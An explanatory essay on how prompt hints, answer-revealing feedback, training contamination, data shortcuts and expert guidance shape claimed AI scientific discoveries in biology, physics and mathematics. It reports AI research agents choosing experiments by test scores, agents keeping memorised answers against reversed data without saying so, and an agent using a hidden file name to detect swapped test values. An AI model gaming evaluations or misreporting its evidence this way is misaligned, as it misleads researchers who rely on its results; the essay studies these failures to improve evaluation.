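A checking program also reacts to the model's attempts and stops at the right one, but unlike the ecologist, it doesn't need to know the answer. To check a colouring, it goes through the connections one at a time and looks for matching colours. This would work just as well on a network that nobody has ever coloured, so a model and a checker together can solve new problems. Kambhampati recommends this arrangement. The ecologist's reactions depended on somebody having already explained the mercury, so they wouldn't help with a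 lake that nobody has explained yet.

The program also applies the same rule to every attempt, and other people can rerun it. A person might doubt a wrong answer in one conversation and a right but badly worded one in the next, and could not say afterwards exactly what their tone had given away.

Automatic feedback can still give away the answer. The software in the early self-correction studies compared each answer with a key, and the feedback in *Feedback Friction* came from a model that had the solutions. In both cases, the feedback came from a source that already had the answer, as it would with an informed questioner. But a mathematician who checks a proof line by line, or a biologist who tests a hypothesis in the laboratory, can reject wrong answers without having known the right one beforehand.

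Feedback from a proper checker still affects how much credit the model deserves for a single answer. A model that colours a network on its fifteenth attempt has solved the problem, but it is much less reliable than one that succeeds on its first. Reports of the success should therefore include the number of attempts.

### Choosing the best result afterwards

A user can also collect several answers and choose which to show. This isn't answer leakage, because no hint reaches the model, but here too, more attempts raise the odds that at least one is right. The ecologist could ask the neutral question in ten fresh conversations and show colleagues only the one that mentions beavers. That transcript would contain no hints, and even if it were published in full, readers would learn nothing about the other nine.

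A system that ranks its own answers before anyone sees them offers some protection. Co-Scientist returned five hypotheses about the bacterial islands and ranked the one that matched the unpublished result first. If it had been fourth, Penadés and Costa would have had to pick it out using what they already knew.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) showed in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that the ranking itself can be biased in two AI systems that carry out machine learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Researchers normally fit a method to training data, compare versions on validation data, and measure the chosen version's performance once, at the end, on separate test data. Choosing the version with the best test score tends to overstate its performance, because some of that score is luck. If ten methods are equally good and their scores differ only by random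 error, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

Luo and colleagues gave the systems an invented puzzle about rows of coloured shapes, so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training. From each of 20 projects per system, they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

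| | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best candidate by training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Chose the worst candidate by training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. Test scores clearly influenced both systems, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate almost half the time when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory still chose the best candidate more often than any other, so test scores weren't the only factor in its choices. The bias was also hard to detect afterwards. A language model checking for it was right 53.5% of the time when given only the finished paper, barely better than chance, and 70% of the time when also given the logs and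 code.

### Thirty drug candidates for leukaemia

Co-Scientist and oncologists both helped select existing drugs to test as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Gottweis and colleagues gave the oncologists the system's 30 top-ranked candidates, and the oncologists chose five for laboratory tests. Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited leukaemia cells.

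Co-Scientist and the oncologists together had a success rate of three out of five. The main text of the paper reports no laboratory tests of the other 25 candidates. Based on the laboratory results, the system's list of 30 could have contained anywhere from three good drugs (10%), if none of those 25 worked, to 28 (93%), if all of them did.

The oncologists didn't know which drugs would pass, so their position differed from that of the ecologist and Penadés. But they knew a lot about leukaemia, and they favoured drugs that act on several disease processes and have earlier evidence of relevance to the disease. Binimetinib, for example, had already been through a clinical trial in leukaemia patients, with limited success. Drugs with such a history are more likely to give a positive result in a dish, whoever suggested them. An expert spent less than one hour on the opening prompt, while reviewing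 and selecting candidates took about three hours.

A second run came closer to testing the system alone. Gottweis and colleagues asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and gave Co-Scientist no expert feedback or outside data while it worked. Experts then "reviewed and selected the top three" for testing, so it is unclear whether they took the system's first three or chose their own. One of the three, KIRA6, worked, and was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against a non-leukaemia control line. However, two of the other three leukaemia lines needed a higher dose than the control did.

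One success in three is a lower rate than the first run's three in five, as one would expect if earlier evidence and expert choice had helped in that run. With only eight drugs, the difference could just as easily be chance. To separate the system's contribution from the oncologists', the laboratory could have tested five more drugs picked at random from the 30, and another five that the oncologists chose without seeing the list.

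## Could the answer have come from somewhere other than the prompt?

If a model tells the ecologist that beavers are behind the mercury, it may have followed a hint in the prompt. It may also have read about the lake during training, found a report online, picked up on an irrelevant pattern in the data, or ruled out the other options. A neutral prompt prevents none of these, so a company that publishes one has addressed only part of the suspicion. Critics who blame every doubtful success on a leading prompt will often be wrong for the same reason.

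### Other routes to a right answer

Contamination means that the answer, or text close to it, is in the model's training data. Suppose the ecologist's student put a draft thesis on a university website two years ago. A model trained on that page might name the beavers no matter what the ecologist asked about the lake. Retrieval means that a model with a search tool finds the thesis while working on the question.

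A data shortcut is a feature of the data that correlates with the right answer but doesn't explain it. Suppose the ecologist supplies samples from fifty lakes, and one laboratory happened to analyse all the samples from below beaver dams. A program could predict high mercury from that laboratory's file format without learning anything about flooded soil.

A model can answer by elimination only if it has a short list of options. If a question about a lake lists beavers, a coral reef, a whaling station and a desalination plant as the options, the model can pick the beavers without any data about the lake.

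Testers can make the prompt neutral, switch off search, or change the data so that they support a different answer. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

| How the model got the answer | Neutral prompt | Search switched off | Data changed to support another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed hints in the prompt | Usually fails | Still succeeds | Keeps the hinted answer |
| Remembered it from training | Still succeeds | Still succeeds | Keeps the remembered answer |
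| Found it online | Still succeeds | Fails | Keeps the published answer |
| Used a data shortcut | Still succeeds | Still succeeds | Changes only if the shortcut changes too |
| Eliminated the other options | Succeeds if the options stay the same | Usually succeeds | Often changes, but survives if testers merely delete the evidence |
| Worked it out from the data | Still succeeds | Still succeeds | Changes to match the data |

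In real cases the source is harder to identify, because a model can combine several routes. For example, a model trained on the thesis may connect it with "trout in one mountain lake" only when the prompt mentions beavers. It would then fail with the neutral prompt, even though its answer to the hinted prompt came from its training. Failure without search is also ambiguous, since the model may have needed the web only for ordinary background. A log of the pages it opened is better evidence. Co-Scientist could have learned about the stolen phage tails from the prompt, the web or its training, because the 2023 paper was available through all three.

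### Does the answer depend on the data?

Many tests of AI scientists supply a question and a dataset and mark only the final answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, examined whether the dataset made any difference. They took 18 multiple-choice questions based on published studies of single cells, each with a file recording how active every gene is in every cell. They then made three altered versions of each file:

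- one with the cells and genes in a different order and the samples renamed, which left the evidence intact
- one without the evidence for the right answer
- one with the evidence reversed, so that the data supported a different option

A simple statistic chosen in advance confirmed that each edit had worked. Agents running on Claude and GPT models then answered every version, with the same prompt each time and no web access.

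One question was which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, and all 16 runs got it right. Zhang and Li then deleted PECAM1 from the file. All 16 runs still chose it, and only three reported that the data could not answer the question. Claude Opus 5.5 found that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". When Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 with those of PAX7, a gene typical of muscle stem cells, 11 of the 16 runs still chose PECAM1.

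The table below shows the results across all 18 questions. In the "evidence-grounded" column, a right answer counts only if the agent also changed or qualified it when the evidence was removed, and switched answers when the evidence was reversed.

| Model | Right with the data | Right without the data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
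| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it, but only 41% of their answers met the stricter standard. In about one run in five, the agent seemed to choose by elimination, because it kept its answer when the evidence was removed but switched when the data favoured another option. In a similar share of runs, the agent kept its original answer in both cases, as a model relying on memory would.

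Zhang and Li tested the role of memory by replacing the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with the data barely changed, so the agents could already do the analysis. With the codes, they also followed reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names. Memory is probably most of the explanation, but it may not be all of it, because the codes also removed any other clues in the names.

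Sticking with the textbook answer can be sensible, since a good biologist wouldn't believe a file in which PAX7 marks blood vessels. But a biologist who distrusted the file would presumably say so, and most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents also didn't do much better when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary. They followed a shift in the proportions of cell types 67% of the time, compared with 61% for reversals overall.

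This habit matters more for discoveries than for exam questions, because a discovery often consists of data that contradict what everyone believed. Someone who checks only the prompt can't see this habit.

People who edit data can also leak answers. While Zhang and Li were developing the test, one agent found a file name hidden in the header of a compressed file and used it to work out which values they had swapped. They then passed every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove such traces.

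Having a second model read the transcripts did not solve the problem. When Zhang and Li gave a model the original answer key and asked it to grade the runs, it usually gave higher scores to runs that ignored reversed data than to runs that followed it. The model graded much better after they told it that matching the key was not enough.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

An agent can use its data and still misunderstand why its answer works. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, had coding agents study a simulated light detector buried in ice. Muons and electrons both give off light, and the agents had to find a way to tell them apart by the light's arrival times. One known method measures the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. The share is larger for muons because one short stretch of a muon's track sends its light straight at the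 detector.

Eulig varied how much the prompt gave away, with five runs of Claude Opus 4.6 for each version:

| What the prompt contained | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The research question | 0 of 5 |
| The question, three distances to test and a five-step procedure | 0 of 5 |
| The question, the same distances and two named methods, with a false claim about one | 3 of 5 |
| The formula and the physics behind it | 5 of 5 |

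Five runs per version is a small sample, and newer models might need less help. Still, the agents could clearly carry out the method long before they could think of it, so a demonstration with the fullest prompt would have been very misleading. All five agents that received the false claim checked it against their data and rejected it, so it did little harm.

Given only the research question, three of the five agents came up with a measure that looked right, the share of photons arriving in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres this separated the particles well, with 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents explained that electrons produce the sharper early burst, but their data showed the opposite. Within a nanosecond of the first photon, the shares were 17% for electrons and 37% for muons.

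Their measure worked at 10 metres for a different reason. Electrons produce many more photons, and a few of these arrive very late. The late photons stretch the event, so nearly all the others fall into its first quarter. At 25 metres, where few photons reach the detector, both shares were 51%, so the measure was useless.

Eulig found seven correct results with wrong explanations in 28 runs, eight of which used two other models. The prompt did not cause the mistake in the three cases above, since it didn't hint at a method. Anyone who checked only the result at 10 metres would have passed them, but testing the claim at one more distance exposed the mistake.

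Programs that learn from tables of published measurements have a similar weakness. *Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) tested whether a program could predict a material's properties from who had probably made it. One program predicted the authors, journal and year of publication from the material's chemistry, and a second used only those predictions to predict the property. The second program identified the most efficient tenth of perovskite solar cells with 90.0% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for a program that used the chemistry itself. For the most heat-resistant tenth of metal-organic frameworks, a family of porous crystals, the figures were 90.1% and 92.3%.

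These figures are less damning than they look. A program that always answered "no" when asked whether a material was in the top tenth would also be right about 90% of the time. Jablonka compared the programs with random guesses that say "yes" a tenth of the time, which would be right only about 82% of the time. The perovskite result may therefore mean that neither program learned much, and Jablonka acknowledges that the size of the effect depends on how one measures it.

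The results for light-emitting molecules are more convincing. Predictions of the light's colour based on the guessed authors, journals and years were better than using the average, but worse than predictions based on the chemistry. The guesses did not help with batteries.

The same shortcut works for drugs. A program can guess, from a molecule's structure alone, which of 1,815 chemists published it. The right name is among its top five guesses 60% of the time. A second program then predicted whether the molecule would act on a particular protein. It used only those guesses and the protein's name, and was about as accurate as a simple program that used the structure. This makes sense because chemists who specialise in one protein keep making molecules that act on it. But a chemist's habits are little help in judging a kind of molecule that nobody has made before.

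These experiments involved no hints and had no prompt that researchers could rewrite. To find the shortcut, researchers have to test the program on work by chemists whose work was not in its training data.

### The dispute over Claude's DNA pattern

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found an unrecorded pattern in the DNA of certain phages. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says the agents worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen responded that his team had already found the pattern. He had discussed his work with Claude and wondered whether those chats had informed the result.

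The pattern lies next to a gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that writes DNA from an RNA template. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Anthropic believes that Claude was the first to notice a partner gene beside the enzyme's gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the system behind the well-known gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists showed in laboratory tests that the repeats produce separate short RNAs when a phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Nobody knows what the RNAs do or has shown that the system edits genes.

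#### What the agents were told

According to the Chinese news report *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), the search began with one prompt asking Claude to look through a large collection of DNA sequences for noteworthy new reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. They narrowed some 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20, which they wrote up for people to read. One agent noticed the repeats while looking at the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats and searched the literature before reporting a new system.

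If that describes the instructions fully, the prompt was not very leading. It named a type of enzyme but did not mention repeats or a partner gene. The choice of enzyme did narrow the search to a promising area. Anthropic's paper on the work, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), notes that bacterial reverse transcriptases often come with a partner protein and RNAs that don't code for proteins. But this was published knowledge, so a naive questioner could have used it too.

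According to Recul, Mestre told CNN he suspected that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. He said he could not demonstrate that Anthropic had used his work and was not alleging that it took it deliberately. Anthropic says its staff contributed only the opening prompt and the later laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. That makes expert guidance possible, but it isn't evidence that they guided the agents towards the repeats. To settle this, outsiders would need to see every instruction the agents received, including any in the software that coordinated them.

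#### Did Claude learn it from Mestre?

Mestre originally suspected contamination because he kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports his claim that he had described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. If Anthropic had trained the model on those conversations, the model could have contained information about the repeats before the search began. Mestre has stopped using Claude, though Anthropic denies that it learned from his chats, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

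The best public evidence on Anthropic's side comes from records of the agents' work. Yoon and colleagues report that these records show Claude recognising the repeats by examining the DNA directly. They also trace this behaviour to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. The agent therefore probably did see the repeats in the sequence. Memory could still have contributed, because a model that had read about the system might have been more inclined to look there or to think the repeats important. The records might not reveal this, since the experiments with planted hints showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced it.

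Two teams could also have found the pattern independently, since anyone who examines the right stretch of the phages' DNA can see the repeats. Even a close match between the two findings is therefore weak evidence of copying. Mestre called it "essentially the same finding", but outsiders can't yet compare the two because his work is unpublished.

Anthropic could test whether the answer came from training data by scrambling the repeats, leaving the enzyme and its partner gene alone, and running the search again. If the agents still picked out this system and described a row of repeats, the answer would have to come from training data. If they passed over it, training data would be a much less likely source. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model that finished training before Mestre's first relevant chat, or search the original model's training data for his drafts. Until someone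 publishes the results of a test like this, it remains unproven that his chats reached the model's training data or made any difference.

#### Was the finding routine?

Other biologists objected that the discovery was minor, wherever it came from. Lucas Harrington wrote in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The chair and chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. But Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing".

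Harrington's objection is fair about the biology, since the function is still unknown. But a finding's importance is separate from whether the agents made it themselves. The objection also makes Mestre's suspicion somewhat less likely, because if experienced people find such patterns easily, a capable model could find one without having seen anybody's dissertation.

### Models trained only on older text

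Researchers can rule out memory by using a model that could not have read the answer. They can train a model only on text written before a discovery and then ask it about the puzzle that the discovery solved. For recent discoveries, an existing model with search switched off may be enough, because every model has a training cut-off, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing.

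The cut-off date for the training text has to be strict. A scanned book from 1900 may contain an introduction from 1970, and a website may give the wrong date for a document. After a model has learned from the main body of text, developers usually train it to answer questions, and examples written by modern people could bring in modern knowledge. With recent discoveries, the answer may have circulated in talks, theses or grant applications long before it was officially published. A model limited to old text also has much less to learn from, so it may fail simply because it is a weak model.

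Even a perfect training cut-off can't stop the person writing the prompt from giving away the answer. Suppose a model trained only on text from before 1912 is asked to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. They had suggested an unseen planet, dust near the Sun and a small change to Newton's law as explanations. A modern tester who asks whether the shape of space could explain the discrepancy has given away the theory's central idea.

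A more careful tester might ask only what explains Mercury's orbit, but choosing that question also relies on hindsight. In 1911, astronomers were equally puzzled by irregularities in the Moon's motion, which later turned out to come largely from the Earth's uneven rotation. No one could have known then which of the two puzzles required a new theory of gravity.

A model that has never read about general relativity would still be very useful for measuring hints. With an ordinary model, mentioning curved space might help only by triggering recall of a textbook. If a model without that reading succeeded with the hint and failed without it, the tester would know that the hint had supplied something the model could not recall from training.

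## How much did expert guidance contribute to recent results in mathematics and physics?

A tester who asks about Mercury's orbit today already knows general relativity, so some hindsight may always get into the question. Open questions avoid this problem because a tester who doesn't know the answer can't put it in the prompt, even by accident.

A prompt for an open question can still contain guidance. The person writing it can ask for a counterexample rather than a proof, recommend a method, or take the model through an easier case first. That person also chose the problem, perhaps because it looked solvable. They may even have a correct hunch about the answer, which they can unintentionally reveal in the prompt just as they could a known answer.

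When mathematicians or proof-checking software confirm a proof, they establish that the theorem is true, but not how much an expert guided the AI. The same proof would pass if an expert had dictated all of it.

### Two questions with known answers

In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, tested whether GPT-5 Pro could reproduce the improvement between two versions of a paper on gradient descent (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, 2025). Gradient descent looks for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. Both versions were about how long the steps can be if no drop in height is to exceed the one before. The first version proved that steps up to 1/L guarantee this, where L measures how quickly the slope can change, and that steps above 1.75/L do not. The second version proved that all steps up to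 1.75/L guarantee it.

Bubeck gave the model the first version of the paper and asked it to improve the step-size condition. In about 18 minutes, it produced a correct proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L, which closed two-thirds of the gap.

Bubeck's request implied that an improvement was possible, which someone who had read only the first version couldn't be sure of, because the true limit might have been 1/L. But the gap was obvious, and many readers would have asked the same thing. The model's proof also used a different method from the second version's, so Bubeck can't have passed that method on. He adds that OpenAI's internal models, which could think for hours, reached 1.75/L without seeing the paper.

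The physicist Alex Lupsasca, of OpenAI and Vanderbilt University, gave more help. He had recently found unexpected symmetries of an equation that describes unchanging waves around a rotating black hole. These symmetries are transformations that turn any solution of the equation into another solution, and they help to explain why tides don't deform black holes. He used a single sentence to ask GPT-5 Pro, which had no access to his result, for the symmetries.

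| Conversation | Equation in the question | Reasoning time | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Black hole | 5 minutes | Wrong: nothing beyond trivial symmetries |
| Second | Empty space | 10 minutes | Correct |
| Second, continued | Black hole, in the same words as before | 18 minutes | Correct |

The question about the black hole was the same both times, so any hint must have come from the warm-up. The empty-space equation is what remains of the black hole equation when the mass and spin are zero. The two are even more closely related than that, because a change of coordinates turns one into the other exactly. If r is the distance coordinate, x is the cosine of the angle from the axis, M is the mass, a is the spin and Δ = r² − 2Mr + a², the new coordinates are:

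ρ = √(Δ(1 − x²)) and z = (r − M)x

The black hole equation, written in terms of ρ and z, is the same as the empty-space equation. Once the model had solved the warm-up, it could finish by finding these coordinates and translating its answer. That is still respectable work, but much less than finding the symmetries from scratch.

A physicist who didn't know the answer might well have tried the same warm-up, since setting the mass to zero is a standard way to simplify a gravity problem. But the model had just replied that there was nothing to find, and such a physicist might have believed it and stopped. Lupsasca knew the reply was wrong, so his knowledge also helped by giving him a reason to try again.

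He concluded that the warm-up mattered, and it probably did. But he reports only one attempt without it and one with it, and the model also reasoned more than three times as long on the second attempt. If GPT-5 Pro finds the symmetries in one out of three attempts without a warm-up, a failure followed by a success would not be unusual. To measure how much the easier case contributed, one could run twenty fresh conversations with the question alone, twenty with this warm-up, and twenty with a warm-up on an unrelated equation. Bubeck and colleagues warn that results can depend on fine details of the prompt and the follow-up messages, which makes them hard to reproduce.

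### A formula for gluons

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) addresses a question whose answer the physicists partly knew. Gluons are the particles that hold quarks together. To predict how gluons scatter off one another, physicists calculate quantities called amplitudes, starting with the simplest contributions, called tree amplitudes. In a single-minus amplitude, all but one of the gluons spin in the same sense relative to their direction of motion.

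According to a standard argument, these amplitudes are zero whenever more than three gluons take part. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) explains that the calculation produces a factor equal to the square of one gluon's momentum, which is zero for a real gluon. Usually another part of the expression becomes infinite and cancels that zero, but here nothing does. The argument does not hold for a special arrangement of the momenta, called half-collinear, in which the amplitudes can be nonzero.

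The physicists worked out the amplitudes for small numbers of gluons, and a language model then proposed a formula for any number. A later paper on gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, shows why small cases are so useful. According to *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), the amplitude for five gravitons has 44 terms when written out in full. In one region, however, it reduces to:

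([21] + [31] + [41]) × ([32] + [42]) × [43]

Each symbol such as [21] is a number calculated from the momenta of two particles. The three factors contain three terms, two terms and one term, so it isn't hard to guess what the formula for six gravitons might look like. The unsimplified version has 44 terms, which would give very little basis for a guess.

No one could have put the general gluon formula in the prompt, because no one knew it. The small cases also differ from the beavers in the ecologist's prompt. The ecologist chose the beavers from hundreds of facts because they were part of the answer, whereas a physicist who had calculated a few amplitudes would include all of them, whatever the general formula turned out to be.

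The human guidance was still substantial. The physicists chose to look where the standard argument gave zero, and a model asked about these amplitudes without mention of the special arrangement might have repeated that argument. They also calculated the examples from which the model inferred a general formula. That inference is real progress, but it is a much smaller share of the work than "AI discovers a formula" suggests. The physicists could estimate how much the examples helped by giving fresh copies of the model fewer of them and seeing when they stop finding the formula.

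### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A grid with carefully chosen spacing gives slightly more, about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts believed him.

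On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be about 0.014.

#### What the prompt contained

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* includes the full prompt, which an AI wrote. The prompt defines the problem, includes an instruction to "determine whether" Erdős's bound holds, and describes what would count as a proof or a disproof, without favouring either. It contains no suggested method and no claim that anyone had solved the problem.

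The closest thing to guidance is the prompt's last paragraph, which rules out partial progress. This may have kept the model from settling for a small improvement to a known bound, as a mathematician might reasonably have done. But it would have been equally helpful for finding a proof or a disproof.

If OpenAI's staff had let slip in the prompt the common opinion that the unit distance conjecture was true, they would have pushed the model towards the wrong answer. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, collects the reactions of nine mathematicians. One of them, Timothy Gowers, had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it. Another, Arul Shankar, read the model's reasoning and found that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, so it evidently settled on that direction itself.

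#### Gowers's list of hints

Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The measure also has to count the time the expert then needs, because an expert with unlimited time could simply try every possible hint. For the unit distance problem, he proposes starting with these three:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalize it.
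3. Try a sequence of number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes involved bounded.

A number field is a system of numbers made by adding solutions of an equation, such as the square root of −1, to the fractions. Its degree measures how much larger it is than the fractions. Erdős's grid corresponds to a field of degree two.

Gowers points out that the first hint gave more than one bit of information, even though there were only two options, because experts were so sure of the opposite. If an expert gave the conjecture a 1 in 16 chance of being false, for example, learning that it was false would be worth log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

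Two other attempts on the problem had some of this help:

| Hint | OpenAI's internal model | Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a counterexample | Not in the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Generalize the known construction | Not in the prompt | Yes | Only through the user's choice of which idea to pursue |
| Increase the degree, bound the primes | Not in the prompt | Thought of increasing the degree, but found it daunting | Only through the user's choice of which idea to pursue |
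| Outcome | Disproof | No progress | Disproof |

Tsimerman, another of the nine, had worked briefly on the problem before the disproof. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he looked for a counterexample based on number fields of limited degree. He warns that it is tempting to call a finished proof obvious. His own experience supports this, since he is a strong mathematician who had most of the first two hints and still made no progress. Sawin explains that the second hint can mislead because the most natural generalization of Erdős's grid gives the same bound for every number field, so someone who tried it would see no reason to try larger and larger fields.

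The mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a publicly available model, to reproduce the disproof. According to *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a sceptical essay, the user told the model that a disproof already existed, asked for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand on one. The answer was public by then, so the user's choice of idea may have been a hint too. The essay suggests that a program could avoid this by making the model pursue every idea in turn.

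The essay concludes that OpenAI should have tested its older models on the problem before presenting the result as a leap in ability. This is fair, because if an older model needed only to be told that the conjecture was false, the new one may be only slightly better. But the comparison also counts against the view that the prompt supplied the answer, since even the older model apparently needed little more than that hint, and the new model didn't need it.

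#### What people contributed

Much of the human work on the disproof came after the model had produced it. People at OpenAI examined the solution closely only after an automated grader had rated it likely to be correct. They used AI to help check and rewrite it, and outside number theorists confirmed it. Alon and colleagues then simplified the argument, and Sawin worked out a good value for δ. This work made the result clearer and stronger, but it can't have led the model to the disproof.

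People had also contributed a great deal beforehand. The proof relies on published theorems about infinite sequences of number fields, and Alon and colleagues trace its main ideas to earlier papers. Scientific American quotes Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, thinks a similar group of experts could have found the counterexample themselves with about as much effort as the nine spent reading the model's solution. Without the model's claim, though, such a group would have had no particular reason to try.

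OpenAI's staff also chose the problem, but only as one of a collection of Erdős problems that they ran the model on (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI doesn't say how large the collection was. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) notes that Erdős left thousands of questions. Someone who tries many of them is likely to hit some that are easier than they look. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who suspects that a reputation for difficulty can keep people away from a problem with an easy solution. The unit distance problem wasn't obscure, however, since Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, had put it in his top ten a month earlier.

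#### Did OpenAI try many prompts?

OpenAI printed the prompt that worked, which left room for suspicion about earlier prompts. *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (Gasarch, 2026) discusses whether to call the proof AI-generated or AI-assisted. Gasarch trusts Alon and colleagues and chooses "AI-generated", though he thinks there may be a continuum between the two. One of his readers was certain that OpenAI had tried many prompts and tuned the system after each failure. Another replied that the paper describes the process as completely automated.

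If the first reader was right and the staff rewrote the prompt, this would mostly have given the model more attempts, because the staff didn't know the answer. If they had used the prompt to pass on a promising idea from a failed attempt, the idea would appear in the final version, and it doesn't. They could also have passed it on by training the model further, but OpenAI says that it did not target the model at this problem. The number of attempts still matters for judging how reliable the model is. Wood similarly notes that the result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

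### The Jacobian conjecture

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is even easier to check, but there is much less information about how the model found it.

The conjecture, which the mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map turns three numbers into three new ones using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes volumes near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so no two points end up in the same place.

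On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a map that breaks this rule. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

Alpöge had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. By the next day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had checked the map with proof-checking software (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). The conjecture is now known to be false in three or more dimensions and is still open in two.

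#### What Alpöge asked

The main accounts of the discovery don't include the prompt. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the University of Chicago mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem, and that Alpöge thanked both him and Fable. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that this was not a one-line prompt. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, says Alpöge didn't answer Fortune's questions. Roytburg also notes that Alpöge has spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem, so he was capable of giving expert guidance.

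He may have asked Fable to look for a counterexample, or even to look in three dimensions. Neither hint would have come close to revealing the answer. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains why the map would be hard to find by brute force. It uses three polynomials of degree seven in three variables. A general polynomial of this kind has 120 coefficients, so a search would have to choose 360 coefficients that satisfy about 1,300 equations to keep the determinant constant.

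A good idea about the map's structure would have been a far better hint. Tao explains the map in terms of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any one of them can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two form the quadratic. So there are three ways to get the same cubic, just as Alpöge's map sends three points to the same place. If Alpöge had supplied this idea, he would deserve much of the credit for the discovery.

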